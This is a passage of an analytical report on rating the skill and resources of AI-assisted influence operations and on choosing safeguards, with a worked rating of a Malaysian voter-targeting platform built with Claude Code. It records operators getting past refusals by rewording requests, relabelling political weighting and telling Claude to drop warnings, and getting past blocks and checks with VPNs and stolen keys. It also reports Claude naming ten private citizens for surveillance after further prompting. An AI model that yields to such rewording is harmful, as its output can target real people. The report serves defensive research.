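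Agencies have never agreed on what the confidence levels mean. The US National Intelligence University (NIU, 2024) found that all of them gave most weight to source quality, but only some also considered the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the risk of deception. Analysts seemed to choose "moderate" by default. Confidence also can't be completely independent of likelihood. NIU gives the example of analysts who call an invasion almost certain and then report low confidence in that judgement. This makes no sense, because anyone who leaves at most a 5% chance of being wrong is claiming to have good evidence.

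*Human-Centred Risk Mitigation for AI-Mediated Information Manipulation* (2026) has clearer definitions of low, medium and high confidence that a set of accounts and posts belongs to a coordinated operation. Confidence is low if the signals are weak and there is a strong innocent explanation. It is medium if several kinds of evidence agree but doubts remain, and high if the signs of coordination are strong and few innocent explanations are plausible. A rater can adapt these definitions to skill or resources by counting how many kinds of evidence point to the same level. The paper also warns against inferring severity from confidence. A weak sign of an attack on an election commission may need more urgent attention than a thoroughly proven network that nobody reads.

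The percentages help because, without them, one reader may take "likely" to mean 60% and another 95%. Some practitioners doubt their value. A former analyst writes in The Cipher Brief that only a tiny share of the thousands of assessments they wrote or edited used the official scale, and that the scale is too fine for predicting human behaviour. It's true that nobody can distinguish a 78% chance that an operator is advanced from an 82% chance.

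### Grading sources and information

British naval intelligence developed the Admiralty system during the Second World War, and NATO still uses it. An analyst rates the source of each piece of evidence with a letter and the information itself with a number. The labels below come from *Admiralty Scale*, a version for threat-intelligence software.

| Source | Meaning | Information | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
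| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Reliability cannot be judged | 6 | Truth cannot be judged |

F and 6 mean that the analyst doesn't know, so they are not the worst grades. Analysts grade the source (the letter) separately from the information (the number) because a liar can tell the truth and a careful source can make a mistake. If a dismissed employee with a history of making things up sends investigators a list of 60 fake accounts, and the platform confirms all 60, the analyst should grade the list E1.

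Analysts find it hard to keep the two grades apart. Baker and colleagues found in 1968 that people mostly gave matching grades, such as B2 or C3. In 1975 Samet gave US army captains two tasks that should have produced the same ranking of the grades, but a third of the comparisons were inconsistent or ambiguous. Mandel and colleagues (2023) found that analysts were less consistent when judging the same pair of grades a second time if the two did not match, as in A5. It therefore helps to add a sentence explaining any mismatched pair.

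### Evidence for attribution

Attribution, the judgement about who runs or sponsors an operation, needs its own evidence. *Attributing Information Influence Operations* (Pamment and Smith, 2022), written for NATO StratCom COE and the European Centre of Excellence for Countering Hybrid Threats, sets out a framework that sorts this evidence by type and by who can get it.

| Evidence | Open sources | Company data | Classified sources |
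|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | Domain ownership, internet addresses, business ties | Records from inside the platform | Intercepted signals, and company data obtained by warrant |
| Behavioural | Posting patterns and links between accounts | The same, including private accounts and groups | The same, with intercepts and informants |
| Contextual | Content, language, politics and who benefits | The same, with data on earlier takedowns | The same, with secret political assessments |

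They add a legal and ethical assessment of whether naming somebody is proportionate, whether it could lead to a lawsuit and whether it puts the investigator at risk.

An attribution can be strong on one kind of evidence and weak on another. In one example, a journalist joins a closed group that spreads vaccine falsehoods and traces several accounts to a public relations company's web domain. The journalist has high confidence in this technical evidence but only medium confidence in the behavioural and content evidence. In another example, a platform discovers dozens of accounts that one user set up systematically, so its confidence is high on both technical and behavioural evidence. The outside researchers it briefs can add public examples but must take the technical finding on trust.

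Contextual evidence is the easiest to misread. Asking who benefits from a campaign can suggest a sponsor, but operators can design it to look like somebody else's work.

### A worked rating: the platform aimed at Malaysia

Anthropic linked the Malaysian operation to BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a technology company in Istanbul. Malaysiakini's *Istanbul tech firm rejects claims it abused Claude AI* (2026) reports that the company denies that it was involved in, knew about or approved the operation.

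According to Anthropic, the operator used Claude Code, a programming tool, to build a platform that profiled voters in all 222 parliamentary constituencies. It drew on census data and millions of voter records, and exploited disputes over race, religion and royalty. The platform ran about a thousand fake accounts on X and a fake news site called Malaysia Pulse. The operator produced dossiers of invented allegations against an opposition politician and civil society groups.

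The first step is to grade the evidence. These grades are illustrative.

| Claim | Where it comes from | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| The operator built tools for targeting voters, running accounts and rewriting news | Claude chat records | B2 |
| The platform managed about 1,000 fake accounts | Claude chat records and examples found on X | B2 |
| A senior official's account received views in the millions | The operator's dashboard | F6 |
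| The platform was "military-grade" | The operator's sales documents | F6 |
| The company had no part in the operation | The company | F3 |

Anthropic gets a B because it saw the work directly but has an interest in how its product looks. Its information gets a 2 because the detailed evidence comes from one company. The denial gets a 3 because a guilty company would also deny involvement, but the denial could be true if an employee or contractor acted without permission.

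Even if the dashboard was accurate, its view counts would be weak evidence of a real audience, because users could choose how many artificial views each target should receive. Anthropic saw a request for one million views for the Malaysian prime minister's account, but does not report that he or his office knew of it. A thousand accounts could produce a million views with 1,000 each, without any real person watching.

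The operator's skill is more likely intermediate than advanced. The evidence for advanced is that it built original software to get round X's defences, prepared new accounts before using them, and regularly renewed their cookies and internet addresses. But advanced operators also rebuild after a takedown, and nobody has reported this one doing so. Other parts of the operation were limited. Its YouTube channel had one video, and the news site rewrote other people's reporting. With 1,000 accounts for 222 constituencies, the operator had only four or five for each, far too few to match the detail of its voter profiles everywhere at once.

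Claude wrote much of the software, so the rating of the operator's skill without AI should be lower. The operator still had to choose the targets and find the data. When Claude refused a request, the operator negotiated milder wording and kept building.

The resource rating depends on the attribution. A technology company with foreign clients would normally count as an organization, though a very small one might be a team. If one employee acted alone, the level could be individual. The operator sought a contract with Malaysia's communications regulator, but Anthropic found no evidence that it got one, so there is no reason to count a government's resources. The finished rating could look like this.

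| Subject | Judgement on 5 December 2026 | Confidence | What would change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill with AI | Very likely intermediate or advanced, with intermediate the likelier | Moderate. The chat records show the tools, but not how well they worked on X | A rebuilt network would support advanced. Proof that the accounts and software came from a supplier would support intermediate |
| Skill without AI | Likely minimal or intermediate | Low. No earlier work is available for comparison | Campaigns or software from before the operator used AI |
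| Resources | Likely team or organization, with organization the likelier | Low. The staff and budget are unknown | Payroll records, a signed contract, or proof that one person acted alone |
| Operator | Likely the Istanbul company | Moderate. The reported links are clear, but the company denies involvement | Company records, a court finding or another investigation |
| Reach | Very likely Category Two | Moderate. Only X can count the genuine views | Evidence that real communities shared the material |

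The resource judgement can be no more than "likely" because it depends on the company being the operator, which is itself only likely. The skill rating doesn't depend on this, because the software shows what the account holder could do with Claude's help, whoever they were.

A minister who won't read the table needs two or three sentences: "The operator very likely has intermediate or advanced skill when using AI. It is likely to be a company, and we found no evidence that it reached a large audience. We have moderate confidence in the skill rating and low confidence in our estimate of its resources."

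### Separate ratings for an operator and its sponsor

In the campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood, Anthropic found a single user doing work that might have taken a team. The user ran an AI persona called Deadshot with a file of standing instructions, and built a network of about 300 fake influencer accounts. The user also profiled 18 members of the European Parliament, compiled dossiers on UN experts who had criticised the United Arab Emirates (UAE) over Sudan, and created a front organisation that copied a real Swiss group's identity.

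Anthropic linked the operation to UAE government officials with high confidence. The published evidence includes the instruction file, which named senior officials as the intended recipients of the work. By itself, this would be modest evidence, because a contractor hoping for business could also address reports to senior officials. Anthropic may have had stronger evidence that it did not publish.

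| Entry | Resource range | Confidence | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Individual to team | Low | Only one user is visible, but that person funded the account network and may have had colleagues |
| Sponsor, if the attribution is right | Government | High | The UAE has public money, diplomats and lasting institutions |
| Money spent on this operation | Unknown | Not assessed | No budget is public |

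One person seems to have run all of this campaign, so banning the user may stop the work for a while, but a government could hire somebody else the next week. A single rating could therefore mislead. "Government" would suggest a large staff that could easily survive the loss of one Claude account, while "individual" would suggest that a ban might end the campaign. The earlier comparison of resources with reach listed this campaign at government level, which describes the sponsor's means, not the size of the team.

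The sponsor's total resources also don't show how much it committed to the operation. A wealthy state can give a contractor a small budget, and officials can commission work without their government's full support. The entry should name the officials or department responsible if the evidence supports it, and otherwise leave the chain of command unspecified.

### Common errors

Raters sometimes believe an operator's sales claims. The sign of this error is a number or adjective that comes only from a brochure, a dashboard or a report to a superior, such as the Social Design Agency's inflated accounts of its own success. The quickest check is to delete everything the operator said about itself and see whether the remaining evidence supports the same rating. The Malaysian rating stays the same without "military-grade" because it gave that phrase no weight.

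Polished work can also lead raters to infer a state sponsor. A report that makes this error calls the operation "professional" or "coordinated" but cites no payment, instruction or login that leads to a government. The French agency's 70 news sites looked like a large programme, yet Anthropic found no evidence of state direction. Malaysia Pulse republished articles from Chinese and Russian state-aligned outlets, including Xinhua and Sputnik, and removed the attribution. That might suggest a foreign government, but copying articles is also a free way to fill a fake news site. In the collection that Smith and colleagues edited, Eneken Tikk and Mika Kerttunen similarly warn against inferring a government's future political intentions from an operation's technical features.

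Once a rater links a new campaign to a notorious group, the group's past successes can easily raise the score without any new evidence. When Pamment and Smith reviewed 59 reports on influence operations, actors located in Russia were by far the most frequently named. They think investigators' familiarity with Russian methods, the legal precedents for naming Russia and a strategic focus on it had heavily skewed the results.

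Names are a further source of confusion. Roa, Suarez-Roman and Tapiador (2025), in *Hesperus is Phosphorus*, found 3,287 names for threat actors in 13,371 reports. The number is high mostly because each security company uses its own naming system. Companies can also disagree about who carried out the same activity. *Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2025) explains that some give more weight to shared infrastructure and others to related malicious software. Both papers concern hacking, but influence operators pick up aliases in the same way. A team can test whether a name has affected a rating by giving a second rater the same evidence with the name removed. If the second score is lower, the name had raised the first.

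Counting one source twice is particularly easy after a well-publicised case. CNA published *AI firm Anthropic says it disrupted election manipulation operation targeting voters* (2026) on 11 September, and The Straits Times published *AI influence operation targeting voters a threat to Malaysia, says MCA* (2026) the next day. Both relied on Anthropic for their accounts of the operation. Someone who counted them as confirmation would wrongly raise the operation's evidence rating from B2 to B1. Researchers do this too. Of the 59 reports that Pamment and Smith reviewed, 26 cited somebody else's attribution and another ten added evidence to one. A rater can avoid double counting by tracing each claim back to whoever first saw the evidence and counting only those people.

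Old ratings also stay in use after the facts have changed. A rating of the Malaysian platform made on 11 September would lack the company's denial, which Malaysiakini reported four days later. A rating made before an operator had a good coding model could be badly out of date. The signs of an outdated rating are a missing date, or a recent date on a rating that relies on two-year-old evidence. ODNI requires analysts to explain how a major judgement agrees with or differs from earlier ones, and warns them not to let old judgements constrain them unduly. A team could also give each rating an expiry date, perhaps six months away, and review it sooner if the operator loses its accounts or gets new tools.

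### Raters' interests

AI companies investigate the misuse of their own products and choose which cases to publish. Anthropic reports that Claude refused several of the Malaysian operator's requests, that it stopped some operations before they found an audience, and that its most capable models played no part in the misuse except in one case of illicit copying. These claims may be true, but they are also what the company would want customers and regulators to hear. Anthropic also has a weaker interest in reporting that Claude made an operation much more powerful, because that would suggest Claude is powerful. OpenAI had an even more direct interest when it assessed accounts spreading a false story about ChatGPT.

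Platforms and security firms have interests of their own. Pamment and Smith argue that platforms benefit from presenting influence operations as isolated incidents instead of signs of flaws in their systems, and that access to markets can affect whom they name. Private intelligence companies sometimes offer their reports to journalists to win customers. Outside researchers who depend on a platform for early information are also unlikely to contradict it.

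Governments are involved in some of the cases they judge. The Straits Times reports that Malaysia's communications regulator is reviewing the operation, although the operator had tried to sell its services to the regulator. *Tjekdet's AI-chatbot blev misbrugt til at sprede politisk propaganda* (2026) reports that the Malaysian government has asked Anthropic for information. The prime minister was the intended beneficiary of the million artificial views. None of this shows that the regulator or the government did anything wrong, but an outside review would be more convincing.

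American agencies have had a similar argument about their assessment of Russian interference in the 2016 election. According to Wiggins (2025), the CIA's director released a critical review in July 2025 and blamed former agency heads for a politically charged environment. The assessment's main author, now retired, denied that superiors had interfered with its findings on Russia and called the review a political move to placate President Trump. Outsiders can't settle such a dispute without the underlying evidence.

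An interest doesn't make a rating false, and the people with the strongest interests often have the best evidence. Raters should declare any interest alongside the rating. If possible, they should also let someone without that interest see enough of the evidence to produce a second rating.

### How far raters agree

Studies of similar tasks suggest that a single rater is not very reliable. In *Better Together*, Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues (2019) had 15 people score 64 reports on hypothetical intelligence problems, using a detailed marking guide based on ODNI's standards. They measured agreement with a coefficient that is 1 when raters agree perfectly and near 0 when their scores are almost unrelated.

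| Scores used | Agreement | The researchers' description |
|---|---|---|
| One rater | 0.366 | Poor |
| Average of two | 0.498 | Fair |
| Average of three | 0.608 | Borderline good |
| Average of fifteen | 0.897 | Excellent |

The raters had two hours of training and discussed several sample reports before they started, so confusion about the task can't easily explain the poor result for individuals. Removing one criterion, on the use of charts and pictures, raised agreement among three raters to 0.759, almost as high as with six raters using all the criteria. A team with inconsistent ratings may therefore gain almost as much from removing a vague criterion as from adding raters.

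The raters were humanities graduates and doctoral students, not intelligence analysts, and they judged the quality of reports, not the skill of operators. Professionals might agree more, but real cases are messier than invented ones, which might reduce agreement. More training may help. *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman*, a related study, concludes that training can substantially improve agreement.

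Experts on influence operations also disagree about difficult material. In *Manufactured Divisiveness* (2026), three experts labelled 102 items, many of them deliberately borderline, for hostile content. Agreement between pairs of experts, corrected for chance, ranged from 0.37 to 0.50. The researchers also tested 19 AI models, and each expert's labels best matched those of a different model. A team that used one model to settle disagreements might therefore be favouring the expert whose labels were closest to that model's.

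Finer categories make agreement harder. *Graph-Based Detection of Disinformation Narrative Diffusion between Russian and Ukrainian Telegram Channels* (2026) reports agreement of about 0.89 on a yes-or-no label, 0.72 on broad narratives and 0.63 on specific ones. A seven-level skill scale will probably produce more disagreement than a three-level one, which is another reason to give ranges.

None of these studies tested ratings of an influence operator's skill or resources. Until somebody does, it would be sensible to have three people rate each important case separately before they discuss it. They shouldn't average the levels, but they can publish the middle rating with the highest and lowest, so that readers know if one rater chose minimal and another chose expert.

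## Using ratings to choose safeguards for AI models

An AI developer can use the skill rating to estimate whether an operator will find a way round a safeguard, and the resource level to estimate whether the operator can pay for another tool. If investigators have rated the operator both with and without AI, the difference is roughly how much capability a safeguard could remove. For example, the student with the ten-language bulletin would be left with one language, while a state broadcaster would work somewhat more slowly.

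Developers have six main safeguards. Models can refuse requests. Account checks require customers to give a phone number or payment details and limit how much each can use. Regional blocks shut out whole countries. Detection systems search for coordinated use across many conversations or accounts. Companies can also ban accounts and share indicators of an operation, such as its web addresses and usernames, with each other.

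### How operators respond to each safeguard

The table groups operators into three tiers by resources, because there are too few public cases to fill all six STIX levels. Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic's September 2026 report and several OpenAI reports, including *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). Cells without good evidence are blank.

| Safeguard | Individual | Private organization | State-backed operator |
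|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | | Slowed. The operator of the Malaysian platform negotiated milder wording and kept building | Moved. The campaign against Sanae Takaichi went ahead without ChatGPT |
| Account checks | Slowed at most. One man in Bangladesh used 29 accounts | | Not stopped. Iranian users registered with foreign phone numbers |
| Regional blocks | | Not stopped. The Data Center Bandwagon team hid its location | Not stopped. The Iranian users hid theirs too |
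| Detection | Caught. Anthropic's own investigators found the man in Bangladesh | Caught. Anthropic's systems flagged the Malaysian platform | Caught. They also flagged four accounts working for Russian state media |
| Bans | Anthropic expects the man in Bangladesh to try again | Returned or moved. Stop News came back to ChatGPT, and the actor behind A2Z turned up on Claude | |
| Shared indicators | Caught. A tip from OpenAI led Anthropic to the Kenyan operator | Recognised. OpenAI linked A2Z to a later operation after reading Anthropic's account of it | |

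None of these operators is known to have given up, but the safeguards may still stop many casual operators. Someone who asks for fifty fake voters, gets a refusal and doesn't try again will not appear in a threat report, and nobody outside the companies can count such cases.

The companies also say little about what happens after a ban. The French agency with the 70 news sites may have stopped this work, or it may have switched to another model right away.

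### Refusals

Refusals are a weak defence against influence operations because most requests look harmless. OpenAI describes a "gray zone" of tasks, such as translating a text or building a website, that could be innocent or abusive. The Kenyan operator, for example, used one template for both political posts and retail advertising. A model that refused to write batches of 50 chatty tweets would have stopped the propaganda, but it would also have blocked advertising for many shops.

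Operators can also reword a request or give Claude further instructions. In the Central African Republic, Claude objected to the political weighting in a system for scoring staff, so the operator kept the weighting under a neutral label. In a Russian state media case, a user told Claude to drop its warnings about unverified claims. Anthropic reports a more serious failure in a Chinese surveillance case. Claude first refused to write a weekly report on suppressing unrest, but after further prompting it named ten private citizens as targets for measures such as interrogation and close monitoring.

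Refusals matter most when a request could hurt a particular person. The operator in the Central African Republic wanted to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. OpenAI reports that the Data Center Bandwagon team asked ChatGPT for insults about the Chinese dissident Li Ying, and that it refused to write personal attacks on him. A developer should refuse such requests even if the operator can get the text elsewhere, because few ordinary customers need this kind of help and a delay may give the target time to prepare.

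### Account checks and regional blocks

Account checks and regional blocks mostly add to an operator's costs. OpenAI does not allow access from China, and Anthropic blocks Iran, but operators in both countries used virtual private networks (VPNs) to appear to be somewhere else. VPNs are cheap and popular, so using one is no evidence of skill.

Operators can also pay someone else to get past the checks. Google Cloud describes professional services that give hostile actors anonymous access to premium models, along with software that registers accounts automatically. Hackers described in Anthropic's report avoided registration by using a company's stolen access key for about three weeks. One seller of discounted access to Claude secretly passed customers' requests to a different model and stole their Anthropic login details.

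Evasion sometimes leaves evidence that can link cases. Anthropic found that users in two of three linked Chinese surveillance cases had used the same VPN exit point, the server from which traffic rejoins the public internet. Unrelated users can share an exit point, so a match is weak evidence of a connection by itself, but it can support stronger evidence.

### Detection, bans and sharing

Detection has caught operators in all three tiers, although the reports leave out anyone it missed. It works partly because automation makes operators repetitive. The man in Bangladesh requested the same numbers of headlines, stories and picture prompts in every batch. The operator of the United Arab Emirates campaign used one instruction file across hundreds of conversations. Even a well-funded operator has to repeat itself if it wants to work at scale without supervising every request.

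The MEK-aligned network was less obvious because its users did not share account infrastructure or visibly coordinate. But they followed the same playbook in every workspace, which helped show that they belonged together. Detection would probably work less well against a patient operator who wrote each request from scratch.

Bans are quick, but they leave the rest of an operation in place. OpenAI banned the ChatGPT accounts behind Nine—emdash Line, a network from China that attacked the Philippine president and Hong Kong's democracy activists. Part of the network kept posting on X until the Philippine news site Philstar found it independently.

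Stop News, the operation apparently run by a Russian marketing company, returned after OpenAI and others disrupted it in 2024. This time its operators asked ChatGPT for far fewer images and used other companies' tools to make videos. They still had trouble finding an audience, and there was little sign that the new tools had helped. The main X account had 172 followers in August 2025, and none of its posts had more than four retweets.

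Sharing indicators makes it harder for operators to move between companies. In the Kenyan case, OpenAI shared a tip about repeat activity on its own platform, and Anthropic then found the operator using Claude. Sharing also works between AI developers and social networks. OpenAI began investigating No Bell, the operation with the invented Dr Godsin, after a lead from Meta. OpenAI closed the ChatGPT account the operators used for writing, and Meta removed several Facebook pages where they published.

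A good indicator is hard for an operator to change. For the French agency, Anthropic published a technical identifier that ties the network's sites to a single hosting account. Changing a site's name would not remove it. But indicators are of little use to AI developers once an operator runs a model on its own computers.

### CopyCop's own models

CopyCop, a Russian network also known as Storm-1516, is the best-documented influence operation with its own models. Recorded Future counted more than 300 websites that CopyCop set up in 2025, which posed as local newspapers, political parties and fact-checkers. John Mark Dougan, an American living in Moscow, very likely runs them with support from a Moscow think tank and the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service.

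Recorded Future concludes that CopyCop very likely uses "uncensored" versions of Llama 3, an open-weight model from Meta. Other people had altered these versions to stop them refusing requests. The evidence comes from several places:

- Dougan told French media that he hosted his own models, and a script visible in the interview called Ollama, a program for running them.
- A web address tied to him had a login page for software that people use to chat with self-hosted models.
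- An article on one of the sites included a stray note from the model, which gave January 2023 as the limit of its knowledge. That is close to the limit for the suspected models.
- The Washington Post and the US Treasury had linked Dougan's AI servers to GRU funding.

Dougan likes publicity, so his claims deserve some suspicion, and models often get the limits of their knowledge wrong. The login page and the reports of funding make the overall conclusion much stronger, but the identification of the exact model is less certain.

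Dougan had political reasons for wanting his own model. At a Moscow round table in January 2025, he complained that there were no very good models for amplifying Russian news and called for training without Western bias. He had also asked the Russian state news agency TASS for articles to train on. Even if a commercial model had never refused him, he might have wanted one that took Russia's side by default.

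Recorded Future thinks the switch made CopyCop's work worse. Methods for removing refusals can damage a model's ability to follow instructions. One published text was a request from the model for clearer instructions, and a supposed exclusive about a planned Russian attack ended with the model's remarks on its own objective tone. But the operators of DC Weekly left similar notes in articles made with an OpenAI model, so CopyCop's mistakes may result as much from poor proofreading as from its software.

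CopyCop's success also didn't come from its AI articles. In June 2024, Recorded Future's *Russia-Linked CopyCop Expands to Cover US Elections, Target Political Leaders* (2024) found that the network's new AI-generated content was getting little or no amplification on social media. The material that spreads widely is targeted stories, such as fake interviews with whistleblowers, which friendly influencers promote. The rewritten news mostly makes the sites look real. Of 35 American-themed sites that Recorded Future found in April 2025, only six had carried an original CopyCop story or been mentioned on social media. If every commercial model had refused to rewrite news for Dougan, his websites would have had less content, but the same influencers would still have promoted his targeted stories.

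### Better open-weight models

When a model refuses a request, the operator can turn to the next best option, so the refusal sets them back only by the money and setup time that option requires and any loss of quality. This setback shrinks as the gap between open and closed models narrows.

The gap hardly matters any more for writing articles. GPT-3 could write propaganda that persuaded people in experiments, and many free models are now better than GPT-3. The models CopyCop is suspected of using are small enough to run on a good gaming computer, so an individual could use them without help from military intelligence. Larger models need expensive hardware, but an operator can rent it.

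Refusals are more useful against difficult work, such as building the Malaysian voter-targeting platform or running agents for days with little supervision. An operator who loses access to the best model for these tasks may get slower or less reliable results. This advantage will shrink too if open-weight models keep catching up. A developer that expects this should put more effort into detection and sharing, and keep refusals mainly for clearly harmful requests.

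Many operators use several models at once, so an operator banned from one may not need to find a replacement. The No Bell user asked ChatGPT to write picture prompts for Google's Gemini, and the man in Bangladesh probably sent Claude's prompts to another company's image generator, since Claude could not make pictures. These operators already know how to use a second service, so a ban from the first may delay them by only an afternoon.

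### Why supervised models still catch operators

Safeguards can still be useful even when operators could go elsewhere. Many operators had that option but used American models anyway, and their use of those models exposed them.

The user asked ChatGPT to edit the reports on "cyber special operations" even though the user's programme had its own Chinese models and ChatGPT had already refused to help plan the campaign against Takaichi. OpenAI learned about this large programme from the editing requests. The reports described more than 100 tactics and led OpenAI to a website that it had already linked to Spamouflage in 2024. They also mentioned fake Bluesky accounts in the names of dissidents, and OpenAI found five that impersonated Hui Bo, all created on the same day. ChatGPT doesn't appear to have written the material that OpenAI found online.

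OpenAI found it ironic that Data Center Bandwagon and Tech and Tariffs, two Chinese campaigns about American technology policy, both used American AI. It can't say why. The American models may have written better English, or staff may have preferred ChatGPT even if their organisation had a secure model of its own. In its October 2025 report, OpenAI thought that some other accounts with apparent links to the Chinese government were used by individuals on their own initiative, not because an institution had decided to use ChatGPT.

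This advantage depends on operators staying careless, and every public report gives them a reason to be more careful. Some have already learned to remove the long dashes that suggest AI wrote their text. The evidence also leaves out operators who use only their own models, so nobody knows how common they are. The reply is therefore a good argument for supervision, but it doesn't show that most capable operators will remain visible.

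### Developers' safety frameworks

The largest AI companies publish safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous capabilities they test for and the protections a model needs once it has those capabilities. The companies disagree about whether to include persuasion.

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework rated models on persuasion. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a model would have reached the highest level if it could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. The second version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), tracks only three areas: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. Persuasion isn't in its second tier of "research categories" either. OpenAI says it will handle persuasion through its rules for how models behave, limits on political campaigning and lobbying,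 and investigations of misuse.

OpenAI's reason was that persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm. Mowshowitz accepts that society has to deal with many aspects of persuasion but thinks this doesn't excuse OpenAI from tracking it. Fortune (2025) reported that safety experts were divided over the new framework as a whole, with some praising its clearer categories.

Before the change, OpenAI had promised not to release a model that presented more than a "medium" risk. Under the framework, a high score for persuasion can no longer hold back a release, though a high score for hacking still has consequences. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in its upcoming model Astra. The framework would not require such a finding for a similar jump in persuasion.

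Google DeepMind moved in the opposite direction and added a level for "harmful manipulation" in September 2025, as Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) reported. The level covers models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in certain high-stakes situations. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from April 2026, keeps the category and puts it under misuse, alongside weapons and cyberattacks.

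Google DeepMind (2026) calls the level "exploratory" and describes how it tests for manipulation. Researchers measure people's attitudes, then randomly assign each person to an AI model explicitly instructed to steer them, a model without such instructions, or a comparison group that uses no AI. Afterwards they measure attitudes again and check whether behaviour has changed. This can show how well a model manipulates somebody who is already talking to it, but not whether an operator could find people to talk to.

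Outsiders also have little control over the result. The independent analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes the latest version of the framework as an improvement but finds that it still relies on the company's internal judgement.

The 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, since revised, had no threshold for persuasion. Anthropic recognised that very persuasive models could be dangerous, but thought the capability was too poorly understood to make firm commitments about it.

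OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all based weapons-related thresholds on the assumed attacker's skill or resources, but they have not done this for influence operations. One threshold in OpenAI's 2025 framework is whether a model would meaningfully help novices make a known biological or chemical weapon. Anthropic's 2025 policy distinguished people with a basic technical background from state programmes with moderate resources. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework referred to a "low-resourced actor". The company's definition of harmful manipulation, however, does not mention who is misusing the model.

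A developer could use the ratings to write a similar threshold for influence operations. For example, it might require stronger safeguards if a model lets one person with minimal skill do work that previously took an advanced team. Testers could give the same assignment to novices with the model, novices without it and an experienced team. This would measure how much the model helps with planning and production, but the developer would still need evidence from real cases to judge reach.

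### Many small operators or a few large ones

Developers have a limited number of investigators, so they have to decide which operators to concentrate on. Anthropic's findings support both focusing on operators with few resources and focusing on those with more. Anthropic reports that AI let operators with few resources work at a far larger scale than they could manage alone, but that the widest genuine reach came through state media.

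Developers could concentrate safeguards on small operators, because AI adds most to what they can do and they have the least money for alternatives. The same refusal or account limit can also affect thousands of them with almost no extra effort. The argument for concentrating on large operators instead is that they already have audiences, so one person writing captions for a television channel may do more damage than a thousand individuals with no readers.

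Whether to aim a safeguard at small or large operators depends on how many people they reach and how much the safeguard would cut that reach. In an invented example, 90 small operators reach 500 people each and ten large ones reach 100,000 each. If no one is counted twice, the small operators reach 45,000 people in total and the large ones reach a million. A safeguard that removes 80% of the small operators' reach protects 36,000 people. A safeguard aimed at the large operators protects more people only if it cuts their reach by more than 3.6%. But a broadcaster that loses its AI tools can ask its staff to write the captions, and its reach may not fall at all.

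The large operators' audiences are therefore a reason to investigate those operators, but not proof that AI safeguards will reduce the audiences. Measuring reach also leaves out harm such as the harassment of dissidents. OpenAI's *AI and the Future of Democratic Defense* argues that it is a mistake to keep measuring China's operations by likes and retweets.

Automatic safeguards suit small operators, and investigators' time is better spent on large ones. For an operator rated as an individual with minimal skill, a ban and a detector for their habits may be enough. If the operator returns with 29 accounts, the developer should improve the detector before anyone spends a month identifying the person behind them.

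For a private organization, sharing indicators deserves more effort, because the organization can afford another subscription and its clients can hire a competitor. For a state-backed operator, the evidence may be the most useful product of an investigation. Closing the account will probably do little to hinder a government, but the names, methods and targets in the account's chat records can help platforms remove the accounts that post the content and help the people under attack protect themselves.

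## Using ratings to set priorities for platforms and governments

Platforms and governments can do things that AI developers can't, such as removing posts, freezing bank accounts and warning voters. But they find more operations than they can investigate, so they have to choose which ones to pursue. For *Tactics, Threats & Targets* (2023), Mirza, Begum and colleagues asked 22 fact-checkers, journalists, platform staff and researchers from 19 organisations how they made this choice. Many of them had no structured way to judge how serious a case was.

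One fact-checker predicted by instinct how far a rumour would spread. Six people said they chose cases largely by what clients or funders wanted, and nine wanted a better way to measure a campaign's impact. Analysts were also too slow. The founder of an AI company said analysts might spend the first two hours of the day working out which story mattered. A platform could then take 12 to 24 hours to check their report, by which time the story had gone viral.

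A data scientist at one platform had a clearer aim, which was to reduce how often people saw harmful posts rather than how many there were. A team with this aim would remove one popular lie before 500 posts that nobody reads. It could still miss a serious case with a tiny audience, such as a threat to an official's life.

The interviews covered only people based in richer countries and took place in 2021, so some teams may work differently now. The researchers thought their findings could support a numerical scoring system, but did not build one.

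### A simple priority calculation

A basic score needs five estimates:

- *a*, the chance that the operator attempts something in a given period
- *r*, the chance that the attempt reaches the audience it needs
- *h*, the harm if it does, in points on a scale that the team has agreed
- *d*, the share of that harm that a particular defence would prevent
- *c*, the cost of the defence, for example in weeks of staff time

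priority = (a × r × h × d) / c

The result is the expected harm the defence prevents per week of work. The team multiplies probabilities and estimates of harm, not skill levels, which cannot be meaningfully multiplied.

The ratings help to estimate *a*, *r* and *d*. Skill affects *r* and *d*, because a skilled operator is better at finding an audience and getting round a defence. Resources affect *a* and *d*, because a well-funded operator can keep trying and replace whatever it loses. Distribution, meaning the accounts, outlets and people that will carry the material, has the most influence on *r*.

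The three operators below and their numbers are invented. A dentist spends his evenings running 200 AI-written accounts that accuse the mayor of selling the market square. An advertising agency runs a dozen fake local news sites for a secret client and may announce the wrong polling date. A state-backed team pays influencers to spread staged videos about candidates. The period is the three months before an election, and 100 points of harm would mean officials had to rerun the election.

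| Operator | a | r | h | Expected harm (a × r × h) | d | c | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dentist | 90% | 5% | 20 | 0.9 | 80% | 1 week | 0.72 |
| Agency | 60% | 30% | 50 | 9 | 40% | 4 weeks | 0.90 |
| State-backed team | 50% | 70% | 80 | 28 | 20% | 10 weeks | 0.56 |

The state-backed team is by far the most dangerous, but it has the lowest priority because the available defence is expensive and prevents little of the harm. The dentist has a higher priority because a week's work on a detector for his habits would deal with most of the problem.

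The score shows which defence prevents the most harm per week of work, but choosing the highest-scoring defences doesn't always prevent the most harm within a budget. With five weeks, the defenders should deal with the agency and the dentist, which prevents 4.32 points of harm. With ten weeks, they should spend all of them on the state-backed team, which prevents 5.6 points, assuming that an unfinished investigation prevents no harm. A team should therefore compare combinations of defences that fit its budget.

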